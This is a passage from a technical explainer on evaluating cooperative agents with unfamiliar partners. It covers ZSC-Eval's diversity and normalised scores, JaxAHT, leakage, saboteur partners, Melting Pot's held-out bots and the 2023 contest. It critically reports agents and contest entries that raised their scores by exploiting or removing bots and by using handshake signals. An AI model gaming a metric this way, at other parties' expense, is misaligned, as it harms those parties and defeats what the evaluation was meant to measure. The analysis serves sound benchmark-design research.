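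Suppose the evaluator counts only two events, onions loaded and soups delivered, and lists them in that order. Partners P and Q both carry onions, by different routes, and partner R only delivers soups. The best response to P delivers 6 soups and loads no onions, so its list is (0, 6). The best response to Q delivers 5 soups, for (0, 5), and the best response to R loads 18 onions, for (18, 0).

| Pair | Determinant |
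|---|---|
| P and Q | $36\times25-30^2=0$ |
| P and R | $36\times324-0^2=11{,}664$ |
| Q and R | $25\times324-0^2=8{,}100$ |

The measure correctly rejects the two onion carriers as a pair. It also ranks P above Q, but only because the best response to P delivers more soup. Dividing each list by its length would remove this bias towards busy partners, and the last two pairs would then tie at 1. The determinant is also always zero when there are more partners than types of event. Wang and colleagues saw the measure rise and then fall towards zero as they enlarged the set, so it can't be used to compare sets of different sizes.

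There are too many possible sets to check all of them, so the toolkit draws sets at random, with probability proportional to their determinants, and keeps the best one. In Coordination Ring, this gave more diverse best responses than selecting partners by their own behaviour. That is weak evidence, because the toolkit's method maximises the measure used in the comparison. The selected partners also used the counters more often, which is more informative because passing items over a counter requires the other cook to respond.

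Two partners' best responses can also differ even when one policy would suit both, because several policies may be equally good with the same partner and training finds only one of them. A more direct check is to pair each partner's best response with every other partner and record the returns in a matrix. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) uses such a matrix to generate partners for training. Its measure, BRDiv, has almost the same name as the determinant but depends on returns. It is high when each partner does well with its own best response and badly with everyone else's. If the best response to P earns as much with Q as Q's own best response does, the two partners differ only superficially, even if their routes look very different.

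*JaxAHT*, the software library for ad hoc teamwork, applies this check to its own test teammates. Returns were generally higher when a teammate played with its own best response, but some teammates also did well with each other's best responses, especially those trained by the same method. An evaluator could merge such teammates or let them share a single weight.

### The best-response-normalised score

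A low return may mean that the agent is poor or that its partner is. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the agent's return with each partner by the return of that partner's best response. The simplest version averages these ratios over the set $S$:

$$\text{normalised score}(\pi)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\sigma\in S}\frac{J(\pi,\sigma)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{BR}(\sigma)$ is the best response to partner $\sigma$. A score of 1 means the agent did as well with every partner as any agent could. ZSC-Eval itself averages only the middle half of the ratios.

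Suppose partner A allows at most 200 points and partner B at most 40.

| | Return with A | Return with B | Mean return | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 150 | 10 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Agent Y | 110 | 36 | 73 | 0.725 |

X has the higher mean return, but Y has the higher normalised score. X reaches 75% of the maximum with A and 25% with B, while Y reaches 55% with A and 90% with B. Normalising makes a point earned with B count five times as much as a point earned with A.

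Neither ranking is wrong. A restaurant chain that employs equal numbers of A and B and wants to sell as much soup as possible should choose X, while a developer who wants every partner to achieve most of the return it could get should choose Y. The normalised score reflects a different objective from the mean return and isn't simply a more accurate version of it. Under the normalised score, falling 10% short with a weak partner is as bad as falling 10% short with a strong one.

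Normalising scores doesn't always change how methods rank. Wang and colleagues tested seven training methods in a football game where three attackers try to score against one defender and a goalkeeper. Mean goals and normalised scores put the methods in the same order, apart from a tie for first place in mean goals. Agents trained by self-play came last with a normalised score of 0.20, and the others ranged from 0.66 to 0.81.

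In Overcooked, Wang and colleagues split their test partners at the median of how well each partner played with its own training partners. Agents got lower normalised scores with the stronger half, a pattern that mean returns would tend to hide. Wang and colleagues explain that the methods generate too few different expert partners for the agents to practise with. The gap could also arise partly from errors in the maximum returns, if training underestimates them more for weak partners and so inflates agents' normalised scores with those partners.

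Dividing an agent's return by the best possible return with the same partner gives the agent credit for what the partner would have done alone. If a cook earns 40 points without help and 50 with the best possible help, an idle agent scores 0.8. Subtracting the idle agent's return from both the numerator and the denominator fixes this, and Melting Pot similarly normalizes scores using both a minimum and a maximum. The ratio can also fall far below zero when agents lose points for mistakes. An agent that gets −20 with a partner whose maximum is 10 scores −2, which cancels out perfect scores with two other partners when the scores are averaged.

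### Tuning and testing in JaxAHT

The largest comparison to use normalised returns so far comes from *JaxAHT*, published in September 2026. Its test teammates combine several of the sources above:

- Scripts, including cooks who specialise in onions or plates, eight rule-based Hanabi players, and foragers who choose food by 12 different rules.
- Agents trained by four algorithms. One is ordinary self-play and the other three deliberately generate varied teammates.
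- Agents derived from records of human play, for Overcooked and the foraging game.

The researchers compared ten algorithms on five tasks: two sizes of the foraging game, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi. For each algorithm and task, they randomly sampled 140 combinations of training settings, except that fictitious co-play had only 90 possible combinations and the Coordination Ring kitchen used a guided search instead. They chose the combination with the best normalised return with a separate set of validation teammates, trained new agents with those settings and five seeds, and only then evaluated them with the test teammates.

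The validation teammates matter because the same algorithm could do well or badly in Cramped Room depending on its settings. Picking the best of 140 combinations using the test teammates would have favoured settings that happened to suit those teammates, making the final scores too high. It would also have given an unfair advantage to algorithms with more settings to try. This much tuning was impractical for most earlier studies. With *JaxAHT*, 300 training runs of one method take about two hours on a single graphics processor, compared with an estimated 202 hours for the older software.

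No algorithm was best on every task, but fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and ROTATE were the strongest overall, and each came first at least once. CoMeDi trains a series of teammates that follow different conventions but stay cooperative when those conventions clash. ROTATE repeatedly creates a teammate with which the current agent does far worse than a best response would, then trains the agent with that teammate. Fictitious co-play's strong results were surprising because its weaknesses had inspired many of the newer methods. The researchers suggest that earlier comparisons may have controlled less carefully for computing power.

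Whether agents benefited from an explicit model of their teammate also depended on the task. The two methods that use such a model beat a plain agent in most of the Overcooked comparisons, made little difference in foraging, and did much worse in the small version of Hanabi. An average over the five tasks would hide these differences. The researchers think teammate models help when teammates take on distinct roles, such as carrying onions or delivering dishes.

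### When an agent beats the best response

Some agents in *JaxAHT* earned more with a teammate than its estimated best response did, which would be impossible if the estimate were exact. An exact best response is impractical to find in most of these games, so *JaxAHT* trained a separate agent with each teammate for 10 million steps, tested all of these agents with every teammate, and took the highest return for each teammate as its maximum. For a few scripted foraging teammates, it could program the best response instead.

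The failures probably occurred because an agent learning from scratch with one difficult teammate may never discover how to work with it. The agents under test had practised with many teammates and could use skills learned with one to work with another.

An underestimated maximum doesn't just raise all scores. It also magnifies the differences between agents with that teammate, which gives the teammate more weight than the evaluator intended. The effect is probably greatest for the teammates that are hardest to learn with. In the example with agents X and Y, suppose the evaluator's figure of 40 for partner B is too low:

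| True maximum with B | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.500 | 0.725 |
| 60 | 0.458 | 0.575 |
| 130 | 0.413 | 0.413 |
| 160 | 0.406 | 0.388 |

If the true maximum exceeds 130, X leads again, even though both agents played exactly as before. Neither ever earned more than 40 with B, so the evaluator could not have spotted the problem from their results.

The revised estimates raise each teammate's maximum to the best return that any agent achieved with it, including the agents under test. This removes scores above 1, but the new maximum can still be too low if every agent missed the best way of playing. Scores also change when somebody tests a better agent, so the maxima need to be published with the scores. The highest of many averages is also partly luck, which biases the maximum upward. Re-estimating the best-scoring pair's average return from new episodes would correct for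 this.

*JaxAHT* suggests that future evaluators could estimate best responses by starting from an agent that already cooperates well with many partners, instead of from scratch. For now, evaluators can easily calculate how wrong a maximum would have to be to change the ranking. A lead that remains after every doubtful maximum is tripled, as Y's does here, is fairly safe.

### Leakage between training and test partners

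If the same method generated the training partners and the held-out test partners, an agent may do well because it has practised with partners very similar to those in the test. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test reaches the agent during training.

ZSC-Eval may favor agents trained with Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP), because HSP builds its training partners much as ZSC-Eval builds its test partners, by rewarding certain events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this similarity, and they based most of their software on HSP's code. The main differences are that ZSC-Eval selects partners by best response and allows a narrower range of preferences. HSP ranked first in 13 of 27 comparisons across nine kitchens and three population sizes, while the next most successful method ranked first in eight. It isn't clear how much of this lead comes from HSP's familiarity with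 this kind of partner. Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because HSP also ranked first of five methods with human players in one of two kitchens.

In *JaxAHT*, three of the algorithms being compared were also used to generate test and validation teammates. The individual teammates differ but come from the same families. CoMeDi, one of the three strongest algorithms in the comparison, is one of these teammate generators. Fictitious co-play has a similar advantage, because it trains with self-play agents and some of the test teammates are self-play agents. *JaxAHT* does report results by type of teammate. COLE, which was often the weakest algorithm, did best with self-play teammates, and the researchers suspect that its training population resembled them.

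A breakdown like this allows a simple test for leakage. For each algorithm, the evaluator removes the partners from that algorithm's family, rescores it and its rivals with the remaining partners, and checks whether its lead shrinks. If it does, part of the original lead came from familiarity with the removed partners.

Jing and colleagues prevented leakage between families by using trained agents only for training and scripts only for testing. The drawback is that people or commercial robots may resemble the trained agents more than the scripts.

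### Partners that sabotage

Some methods create varied partners by training each one to do well with its own teammate and badly with other players. This is meant to teach each partner a different convention, but partners can satisfy the objective in an easier way. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes partners that learn a "handshake", such as a particular opening move, and deliberately ruin the game if the other player doesn't complete it. A low score with such a partner doesn't measure how well the agent cooperates.

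Requiring partners to be competent doesn't exclude saboteurs, which cooperate only with agents that perform a particular handshake. Rahman and colleagues would admit a partner to the test set only if some policy can earn more than a set minimum with it. A saboteur meets this requirement because its best response performs the handshake. Normalising doesn't correct for this, because it divides the agent's return by the high return of that best response. An agent that doesn't perform the handshake still scores close to zero. Selecting partners for their unusual best responses could even favour saboteurs.

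Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, propose a stricter condition, that a partner must be a best response to at least one policy. In their example game, one of the partner's actions gives both players −1, whatever the agent does. A partner trained to minimise the agent's score always chooses this action, so the agent learns nothing from it. The stricter condition rules out the action because it is never the partner's best choice. The partner must instead look for a real weakness in the agent, and an agent that mixes its two actions equally scores at least 0.5 on average.

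The condition is probably too strict a rule for test sets. It would exclude checkpoints, clumsy scripts and most people, because none of these play perfectly with anyone. ZSC-Eval takes a more lenient approach by including the game's own reward in every partner's objective. Its partners gain nothing by punishing strangers, though a few with strong enough preferences may still be obstructive.

Evaluators can also measure sabotage directly. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) adds a boundary to a simple movement game, so that a partner can ruin an episode by crossing it, and measures sabotage as the share of episodes in which this happens. By this measure, even CoMeDi, which was designed to avoid sabotage, produced more of it than the paper's own method.

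In more complex games, a partner that scores well with its best response and close to zero with every other agent may be cooperating only after a handshake, meaning a particular sequence of opening moves. A partner that follows a strict convention without a handshake can produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two, the evaluator can let the best response play the first part of the episode and then replace it with the agent under test. If the agent then does well, the partner probably required a handshake.

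### Kitchens that are too easy

Even a good set of partners won't reveal differences between agents if the task is undemanding. Wang and colleagues found that two of the standard kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, barely distinguished the training methods, and that even self-play agents did well there. *JaxAHT* left both kitchens out of its comparison for this reason.

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. They used kitchens where the cooks must pass ingredients in both directions or take turns in a narrow corridor, and they added a choice of soups to three of the old kitchens, with tomatoes as a second ingredient in two of them. Both changes widened the differences between methods. Agents clearly benefited from practising with a larger population only in the kitchens with added recipes.

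Whether a kitchen is too easy depends on the partners as well as the layout. Forced Coordination failed to separate methods in ZSC-Eval, but it was hard for the self-play agents in *OvercookedV2* when they were paired with agents from other runs. Cramped Room was easy for those self-play agents, but *JaxAHT*, which used more varied teammates, found large differences between agents there. An evaluator who checks whether ordinary self-play agents fail in a kitchen should therefore pair them with the actual test partners.

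### What equal weights assume

Rahman and colleagues and *JaxAHT* both weight every test partner equally. The resulting score would estimate performance in use if the agent met each kind of partner equally often, which is unlikely when the partners were chosen to be as varied as possible. Selecting partners for their differences removes duplicates, but it also gives a rare habit as much influence as a common one. ZSC-Eval deliberately includes unusual partners, so its score is better evidence of how widely an agent can cooperate than of how well it will do with the partners it usually meets.

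A developer who knows how often each kind of partner occurs can use those frequencies as weights. In the example above, with the original maxima, Y has the higher normalised score when A and B are equally common, but X has the higher score if A makes up more than 13/17 (about 76%) of the partners. Publishing the return and estimated maximum for each partner lets other developers redo this calculation for the partners they expect.

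## Melting Pot and its held-out background populations

Melting Pot, a set of test games that DeepMind released in 2021, evaluates agents with held-out partners in mixed-motive games of up to 16 players. Evaluators place one or more of the agents under test among bots they did not encounter in training, then score the tested agents by their own average return. The first version had about 85 tests. Version 2.0, released in 2022, has more than 250, based on over 50 games. Anything that benefits the tested agents raises the score, including gains they make at the bots' expense. In a 2023 contest, several leading teams scored well partly by working against the bots.

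### A familiar game with unfamiliar players

Melting Pot separates a game from its players. The substrate is the game's map, objects and rules. Developers may train agents in it for as long as they like and by any method. A scenario adds a background population of bots that developers must not train with. The agents under test are called the focal population.

Leibo and colleagues chose this design because it makes new tests easier to create. A new test for a single agent can take as much work as designing a computer game, but changing the co-players turns an existing game into a different problem. The agents have already trained in the game, so an unfamiliar map can't explain a low score. The score may still be low for other reasons. For example, the bots may leave less for the agents to earn or lead them into positions they never reached in training.

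The number of focal agents varies because developers often don't know how common their agents will be. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of driverless cars, whose cars may be a small minority on the road or, if they sell well, most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore has several modes:

- In resident mode, focal agents outnumber bots. These scenarios usually test whether the focal agents' cooperation survives a few unfamiliar visitors.
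- In visitor mode, bots outnumber focal agents. Many of these scenarios test whether an agent can notice the majority's habits and adapt to them.
- In universalisation mode, which the first version included, there are no bots, and copies of one focal agent fill every place.

The last mode exposes agents that depend on a division of labour. In a game about chemical reactions, agents trained by a method called OPRE did well in training and with bots, but poorly when the evaluators filled every place with copies of one agent. Some had learned specialised jobs that were useful only if others did the rest.

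The other modes also discourage specialisation. The evaluator fills each focal place with a random agent from the focal population, so a developer can't arrange for one cleaner and one eater to appear together. Agents must either be able to do every job or divide up the roles during the game.

### Four red planters among twelve green ones

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players share a field of 348 berry plants. At the start, a third of the plants are red, a third green and a third blue. Players can eat ripe berries or change the colour of unripe ones. Each player earns 2 points for eating a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. An unripe berry ripens at each step with probability $5\times10^{-6}\,b$, where $b$ is the number of plants of the same colour, so berries ripen fastest when the whole field has one colour.

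An episode lasts 2,000 steps. If players eat every berry as soon as it ripens and the colours stay fixed, the expected harvest with $r$ red, $g$ green and $u$ blue plants is

$$2000\times5\times10^{-6}\,(r^2+g^2+u^2)=0.01\,(r^2+g^2+u^2).$$

This gives about 404 berries for the mixed field and 1,211 for a field of one colour. Everyone gains from agreeing on a colour, but players with different tastes want different ones.

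In scenario 0, four focal agents that prefer red join twelve bots that tend to plant green. If the focal agents resist and keep a quarter of the field red, the harvest is about 757 berries, of which 76 are red. Each focal agent then earns about 66 points, assuming that all players eat equally many berries and the focal agents get every red one. If they let the whole field turn green, they eat no red berries but earn about 76 points each, so they do better by accepting the majority's convention.

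Scenario 1 is the same except that the bots plant red, so the visitors can do well without adapting. An agent that always plants red should therefore do well in scenario 1 and worse in scenario 0, and an average over the two would hide its inflexibility.

In Scenario 0, a visitor that only eats also benefits from the bots' green field, and it loses no time to planting. A high score therefore shows that the agent didn't resist the convention, but not that it helped maintain it.

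### Bots built for a purpose

Making a bot takes three steps. The designer first decides how the bot should behave and looks for a reward that would teach it that behaviour. For the orchard game Commons Harvest, Agapiou and colleagues wanted visitors that overharvest but never attack, so they penalised bots in training for firing the beam that removes other players.

When a behaviour is too complicated to train with a single reward, the designer trains a "puppet", a network that can pursue any of several simple goals on command, and writes a short program that chooses the goal. One puppet in Clean Up cleans the river only when other players are cleaning.

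The second step is training. The bots will have to cope with unknown focal agents, so designers train some of them alongside agents that learn from the game's ordinary rewards and are likely to resemble a developer's submission. The third step is quality control. Each candidate bot plays 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, and the designers reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

Each bot has a known purpose, so failures are easier to interpret than with a random collection of trained agents. Three of the seven cooking games have one scenario with a skilled chef, one with an earlier checkpoint of the same chef, and one with a partner that never moves. An agent that succeeds only with the skilled chef probably relies on its partner to do much of the work. But the quality check tests bots with other bots, so a bot that passes may still behave differently with a submitted agent.

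Melting Pot also relies on developers' honesty, because its test scenarios are public. Agapiou and colleagues allow any training method as long as nobody trains on those scenarios. An evaluator who can't check whether developers followed this rule needs to make new bots, as the organisers of the 2023 contest did.

### Success for the focal group

The main score is the focal per-capita return. If a scenario has a set $F$ of $m$ focal players, and player $i$ collects return $R_i$, then

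$$\text{focal per-capita return}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in F}\mathbb{E}[R_i].$$

Agapiou and colleagues wanted one measure for the whole collection, and they couldn't use collective return because some of the games are zero-sum. The drawback is that the score ignores what happens to the bots.

The game Coins shows how much this can matter. Two players collect coins of two colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking the wrong coin therefore costs the pair 1 point in total. Coins has seven scenarios:

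- In four, the partner retaliates if the agent takes too many of its coins, and the agent earns most by leaving them alone.
- In the other three, the partner always cooperates, always defects, or is one of these two types at random. The agent earns most by taking every coin it can.

With the partner that always cooperates, the agent scores highest by doing as much harm as it can. An average over the seven scenarios therefore rewards agents that cooperate when the partner can punish them and exploit the partner when it can't.

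Free riding doesn't always hurt the group. In scenario 0 of Clean Up, three focal agents join four bots that spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat. The focal agents score highest by only eating apples, which also maximises collective return because the bots already clean enough. To interpret a score, an evaluator has to know for each scenario whether the behaviour that maximises the score also benefits the bots.

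The score also ignores how returns are divided among the focal agents. In one version of Commons Harvest, a single player can guard a room full of apples. Agapiou and colleagues point out that if the total harvest were the same, agents that took turns harvesting would score no higher than agents that shut the others out.

Both versions of Melting Pot suggest two secondary measures of how the bots are affected, their mean return and how equally returns are spread among them. Leibo and colleagues calculated equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, after replacing negative returns with zero. The replacement keeps the measure meaningful when some bots have negative returns, but it treats a return of −100 the same as a return of zero.

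In the Melting Pot experiments, bots usually earned more with prosocial agents, which had trained on the group's mean reward, than with agents that had trained on their own individual rewards. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, which the prosocial agents had not learned well enough to be useful partners. In Chicken, prosocial agents greatly raised the bots' mean return, but the returns were distributed slightly less equally, probably because only some bots found a cooperative agent to exploit.

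This analysis left out resident mode because its scenarios have too few bots to measure equality well. That is a serious gap, since a focal majority can easily gang up on one or two bots. An evaluator can still measure the bots' mean return over many episodes. To find out whether the focal agents caused a low return, the evaluator can replace them with more bots and see how much the original bots earn.

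### A scale from the worst agent to the best

Returns in different games have different scales, so Melting Pot converts them before averaging. If $R$ is the focal per-capita return, the normalised score is

$$\frac{R-R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $R_{\text{worst}}$ and $R_{\text{best}}$ are the lowest and highest returns that any agent achieved in that scenario. This is called min-max normalisation. Two special agents are meant to supply these limits. One acts at random. The other, an exploiter, trains directly in the test scenario with its own return as the reward, which makes it an approximate best response to the bots.

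The exploiter often fails to provide a useful upper limit. Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which their standard exploiter did no better than the random agent, including one in Clean Up and four in the cooking games. In five of the 16, they solved the problem by training an exploiter with another method. One cause of the failures is that strong bots can beat a beginner so consistently that it never learns. Agents that practise with one another avoid this because their opponents improve gradually.

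Selfish training is another cause. When exploiters fill several focal places, each learns to maximise its own return, so they can get stuck in the same dilemma as ordinary agents. In scenario 1 of Clean Up, four focal agents have to do all the cleaning while three bots only eat. If none of the exploiters clean, none of them will eat. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters which share their rewards might be a better upper limit.

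When the exploiter fails, the best of the remaining agents sets the top of the scale, and even poor play can earn a score near 1. Small differences may also look large. If the worst agent earns 10 points and the best earns 12, one point changes the score by 0.5.

The random agent can fail as a lower limit too. In scenario 0 of the cooking games, it scored higher than every other agent because it stayed out of the way of competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them. A normalised score of 1 there means that an agent only matched the random agent.

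In Coins, the random agent's return was so far below the others' that every trained agent seemed to do well. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Agent | Return | Score with the random agent as 0 | Score with the defector as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | −100 | 0 | −5 |
| Defector | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
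| Best agent, which cooperates | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The defector gets $(0+100)/(20+100)=0.83$ without cooperating. If the evaluator sets the zero point at the defector's return, the score measures how much of the benefit of cooperation an agent achieved. Evaluators can reveal such problems by publishing the raw returns of the random agent and the exploiter for every scenario, along with the score of a simple strategy that a good agent should beat.

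### The first baselines

Leibo and colleagues tested three standard training methods in 2021 and ranked V-MPO first, OPRE second and A3C third. When Agapiou and colleagues tested them again in 2022, A3C, renamed ACB, came first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. They think the main reason for the change was PopArt, which rescales rewards during training. V-MPO already had it in 2021, but the other two methods received it only for the second comparison. The scenarios and computing set-up had also changed, so neither ranking is strong evidence about the methods in general. Agapiou and colleagues present their results as a rough guide to what standard methods can do without much tuning.

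Both studies also trained prosocial versions of their agents. These scored lower on average, partly because an agent that receives the group's reward can't easily tell which of its actions helped. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random ones. In the 2022 study, they also came first in several other games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the open version of Commons Harvest.

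In Stag Hunt, cooperation earns a high reward but leaves a player exposed if its co-player defects. Results for this game were inconsistent. In 2021, two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored closer to the random agent in the scenarios. They had practised only cooperation, so defectors could exploit them. In 2022, prosocial agents did best. The 2021 result is still useful as a warning because the agents' failure with strangers could not be seen in their training returns.

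Researchers still use Melting Pot's games, but not always its held-out bots. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and evaluates agents only in the original games, and states that its focus is cooperation rather than generalising to new co-players. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three of the games, with its own metrics, to test whether a method for giving game characters distinct personalities works in new settings. Readers comparing published Melting Pot results need to check whether the scores come from the held-out scenarios.

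### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that attracted more than 100 teams. The competition used four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, and Territory: Rooms, in which players earn points from walls they claim. Teams could study 22 public scenarios, and the organisers made 51 new ones for the final test. Most entries played 80 episodes in each new scenario, while eight weaker entries played 20. Of the 23 teams that reached this stage, eight beat the best earlier baseline.

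Part of the final test was already familiar to the teams. During a ten-day practice phase, the organisers scored entries on 12 of the 51 scenarios and let teams adjust their agents in response. The teams couldn't inspect the bots, but they could keep whichever version scored best. Two scenarios also contained mistakes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*. One in Clean Up used the wrong bot, and one in Territory: Rooms duplicated another, so the same scenario counted twice.

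The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked teams by focal per-capita return. To connect the two, they chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting the welfare of all players. This condition is too weak because it guarantees only that an agent can score well by cooperating, and the agent may score just as well or better without cooperating.

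The winning team used no machine learning. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules that it wrote by hand for each game:

- In Territory: Rooms, each agent begins by turning and firing its painting beam in a fixed sequence. It treats any neighbour that doesn't do the same as a bot. The agents later break through walls and try to remove the bots they can reach from the game.
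- In Clean Up, the agents line up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the river become cleaners and the others only eat. The cleaners also leave to eat once they see enough other players in the water.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents prefer to collect the resource that commits them to defecting.

The agents under test in Territory: Rooms use their opening sequence as a handshake, as some saboteur partners do. This works because all the focal agents in a scenario come from the same team. Other teams had similar ideas. One wanted its agents to cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, but to cooperate only weakly with bots or defect against them.

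Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, especially when the team had written its rules by hand. In one recorded episode, two focal agents removed the only bot from the game and then shared the territory. Attacking can be self-defence in this game, because some bots are aggressors. But the public scenarios also include bots that do nothing, and the winner's published rules for attacking don't distinguish them from aggressors.

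In Allelopathic Harvest, some teams took a different shortcut by giving their agents a preferred colour in advance instead of having them find out which colour the majority plants. Four of the five leading teams whose methods the appendix describes built or trained their agents to favour planting red, although the winner also submitted a version that favoured green.

The average also hid large differences between games. The top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others, and in the organisers' analysis the winner came last of eight selected entries in the prisoner's dilemma. The ranking held when the organisers discarded the best and worst quarters of the episodes, although the scores were then closer together. A few lucky episodes are therefore unlikely to have decided the result, but this doesn't show whether focal return was the right thing to measure.

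Trivedi and colleagues concluded that ranking teams separately in each game and using several measures of welfare would have discouraged these strategies. They had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not allowed for hand-written rules. Evaluators could also mix agents from two teams in the focal places. Agents that attack anyone who doesn't know their signal would then attack each other, and their returns would fall. The organisers' next contest, which Smith and colleagues describe, used language-model agents instead.

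### What the leaders were good at

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest results to find out which abilities contributed to the scores. They used a measurement layout, a statistical model that infers a system's abilities from its results on tasks with known demands. The organisers had labelled each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and the researchers kept seven of these.

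For each entry, the model estimates an ability $\theta_j$ for each demand $j$ and a single base chance $\rho$. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be 1 if scenario $i$ has demand $j$ and 0 if it does not. The predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\Lambda_i=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho+\delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big].$$

For each demand, the model uses the matching ability if the demand is present and the base chance if it is absent. It multiplies these numbers, so a strong ability can't fully make up for a weak one. The observed scores vary around $\Lambda_i$, and the model also estimates how much they vary.

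The estimates for the winner and for an entry by another team, labelled team 4, show how the model separates them:

| | Winner | Team 4 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Predicted score with no demands | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Predicted score if only reciprocity is needed | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The formula gives the predicted scores. When a scenario requires none of the seven abilities, the winner's predicted score is $0.837^7=0.29$, which puts it in the lead. The winner falls behind when a scenario requires reciprocity. Its estimated ability as a visitor was high, at 0.97.

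Higher-scoring entries tended to have higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leaders may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation wasn't needed. They found high base chances among both trained and hand-written agents, so the problem may not be limited to the winner.

There are two reasons to treat this conclusion cautiously. Most demands are absent from most scenarios, so the base chance appears in the product many times and has a large effect on an entry's average. Almost any entry with a high average would therefore have a high base chance, whether or not its developers aimed at undemanding scenarios. Tešić and colleagues also kept only labels that went with lower scores, so scenarios without those demands already tended to be easier.

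The labels are another weakness. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism occurred in exactly the same scenarios, so no analysis of these results could separate their effects. Teaching and sanctioning also always occurred together. Some demands were so rare that the estimates are imprecise. The winner's teaching ability could plausibly be between 0.61 and 0.93, compared with 0.38 to 0.45 for its reciprocity. The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to, so an apparent lack of reciprocity may partly reflect poor play in the games where that label is common.

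For most entries, the model predicted scores better than the entry's overall average did, and nearly as well as less interpretable methods. But this was an easier test than predicting results in new scenarios. Tešić and colleagues divided each entry's results into blocks of five episodes and set aside a fifth of the blocks for testing. An entry with 80 episodes per scenario had 816 blocks, of which 163 were used for testing. Each scenario supplied 16 blocks, and 163 is not a multiple of 16, so at least one scenario must have appeared in both training and testing, and probably most did. Setting aside whole scenarios would show whether the estimated abilities carry over to new ones.

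## Testing language-model agents with unfamiliar partners

Agents in Melting Pot can influence one another only by moving and acting. Agents built on language models can also talk, so they can ask what a partner knows, propose a plan or make a promise. Evaluators still pair these agents with unfamiliar partners and score the outcome, but must reconsider what counts as the agent, what counts as an unfamiliar partner and who assigns the score.

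### What changes when agents can talk

Two language models from different companies start with more in common than two Hanabi agents from separate training runs, because they have learned from much of the same text and can read the same description of a game. In one small game that Hayler and colleagues tested, models wrote programs to play with one another. The programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, following the alphabet, and scored close to the maximum. Training methods that ignore the names of the options lead to a safer, smaller reward.

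Agents that share a language don't necessarily share conventions. In the lamp game where GPT-5.2 misread Gemini 3 Pro's signal, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with the lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. If $q$ is the chance that both players read the lamp in the same way, signalling earns $20q-10$ points on average, which beats the certain 5 points from removing the wall only when $q>0.75$. Nothing in the rules favours either reading, so strangers should remove the wall. The models that Hayler and colleagues paired averaged well below 5 points. More capable models weren't reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking lit the lamp for both animals.

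Small wording changes also affected how the models played, although the payoffs stayed the same. When the signals became a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often and Qwen3-14B less often. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%. In the remaining cases, it lit the lamp whichever animal it saw. An evaluator can measure this sensitivity by rerunning the test with the options renamed or the game translated. Translation is a useful check because some agents rely on alphabetical order, which can differ between languages. For example, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

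An agent includes its prompt and its harness, the code that decides what the model sees at each step. Changing these can change its score considerably. On the Hard setting in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), Gemma-4-31B scored 0.7% for coordination when it had the full rules of the underlying game, and 8.8% when it also received rules about coordinating and cues during play.

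A prompt can replace a convention. Hayler and colleagues gave every agent a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, and the models then consistently removed the wall. Independent developers could agree on such an instruction, much as other-play assumes that they agree on a training method. But if the evaluator supplies it, the agents already share a rule, and the score may overstate how well agents with privately written prompts would cooperate. The instruction also did harm in games where partners could form a convention as they played, because agents kept choosing the safe option.

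An evaluator who has no training runs to repeat must also decide what counts as two separate agents. Hayler and colleagues treat each program that a model writes as the result of a separate run. Programs that the same model wrote from the same prompt still did worse with each other than with copies of themselves. Pairing different models is closer to what happens when two companies' agents meet.

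### The Concordia contest

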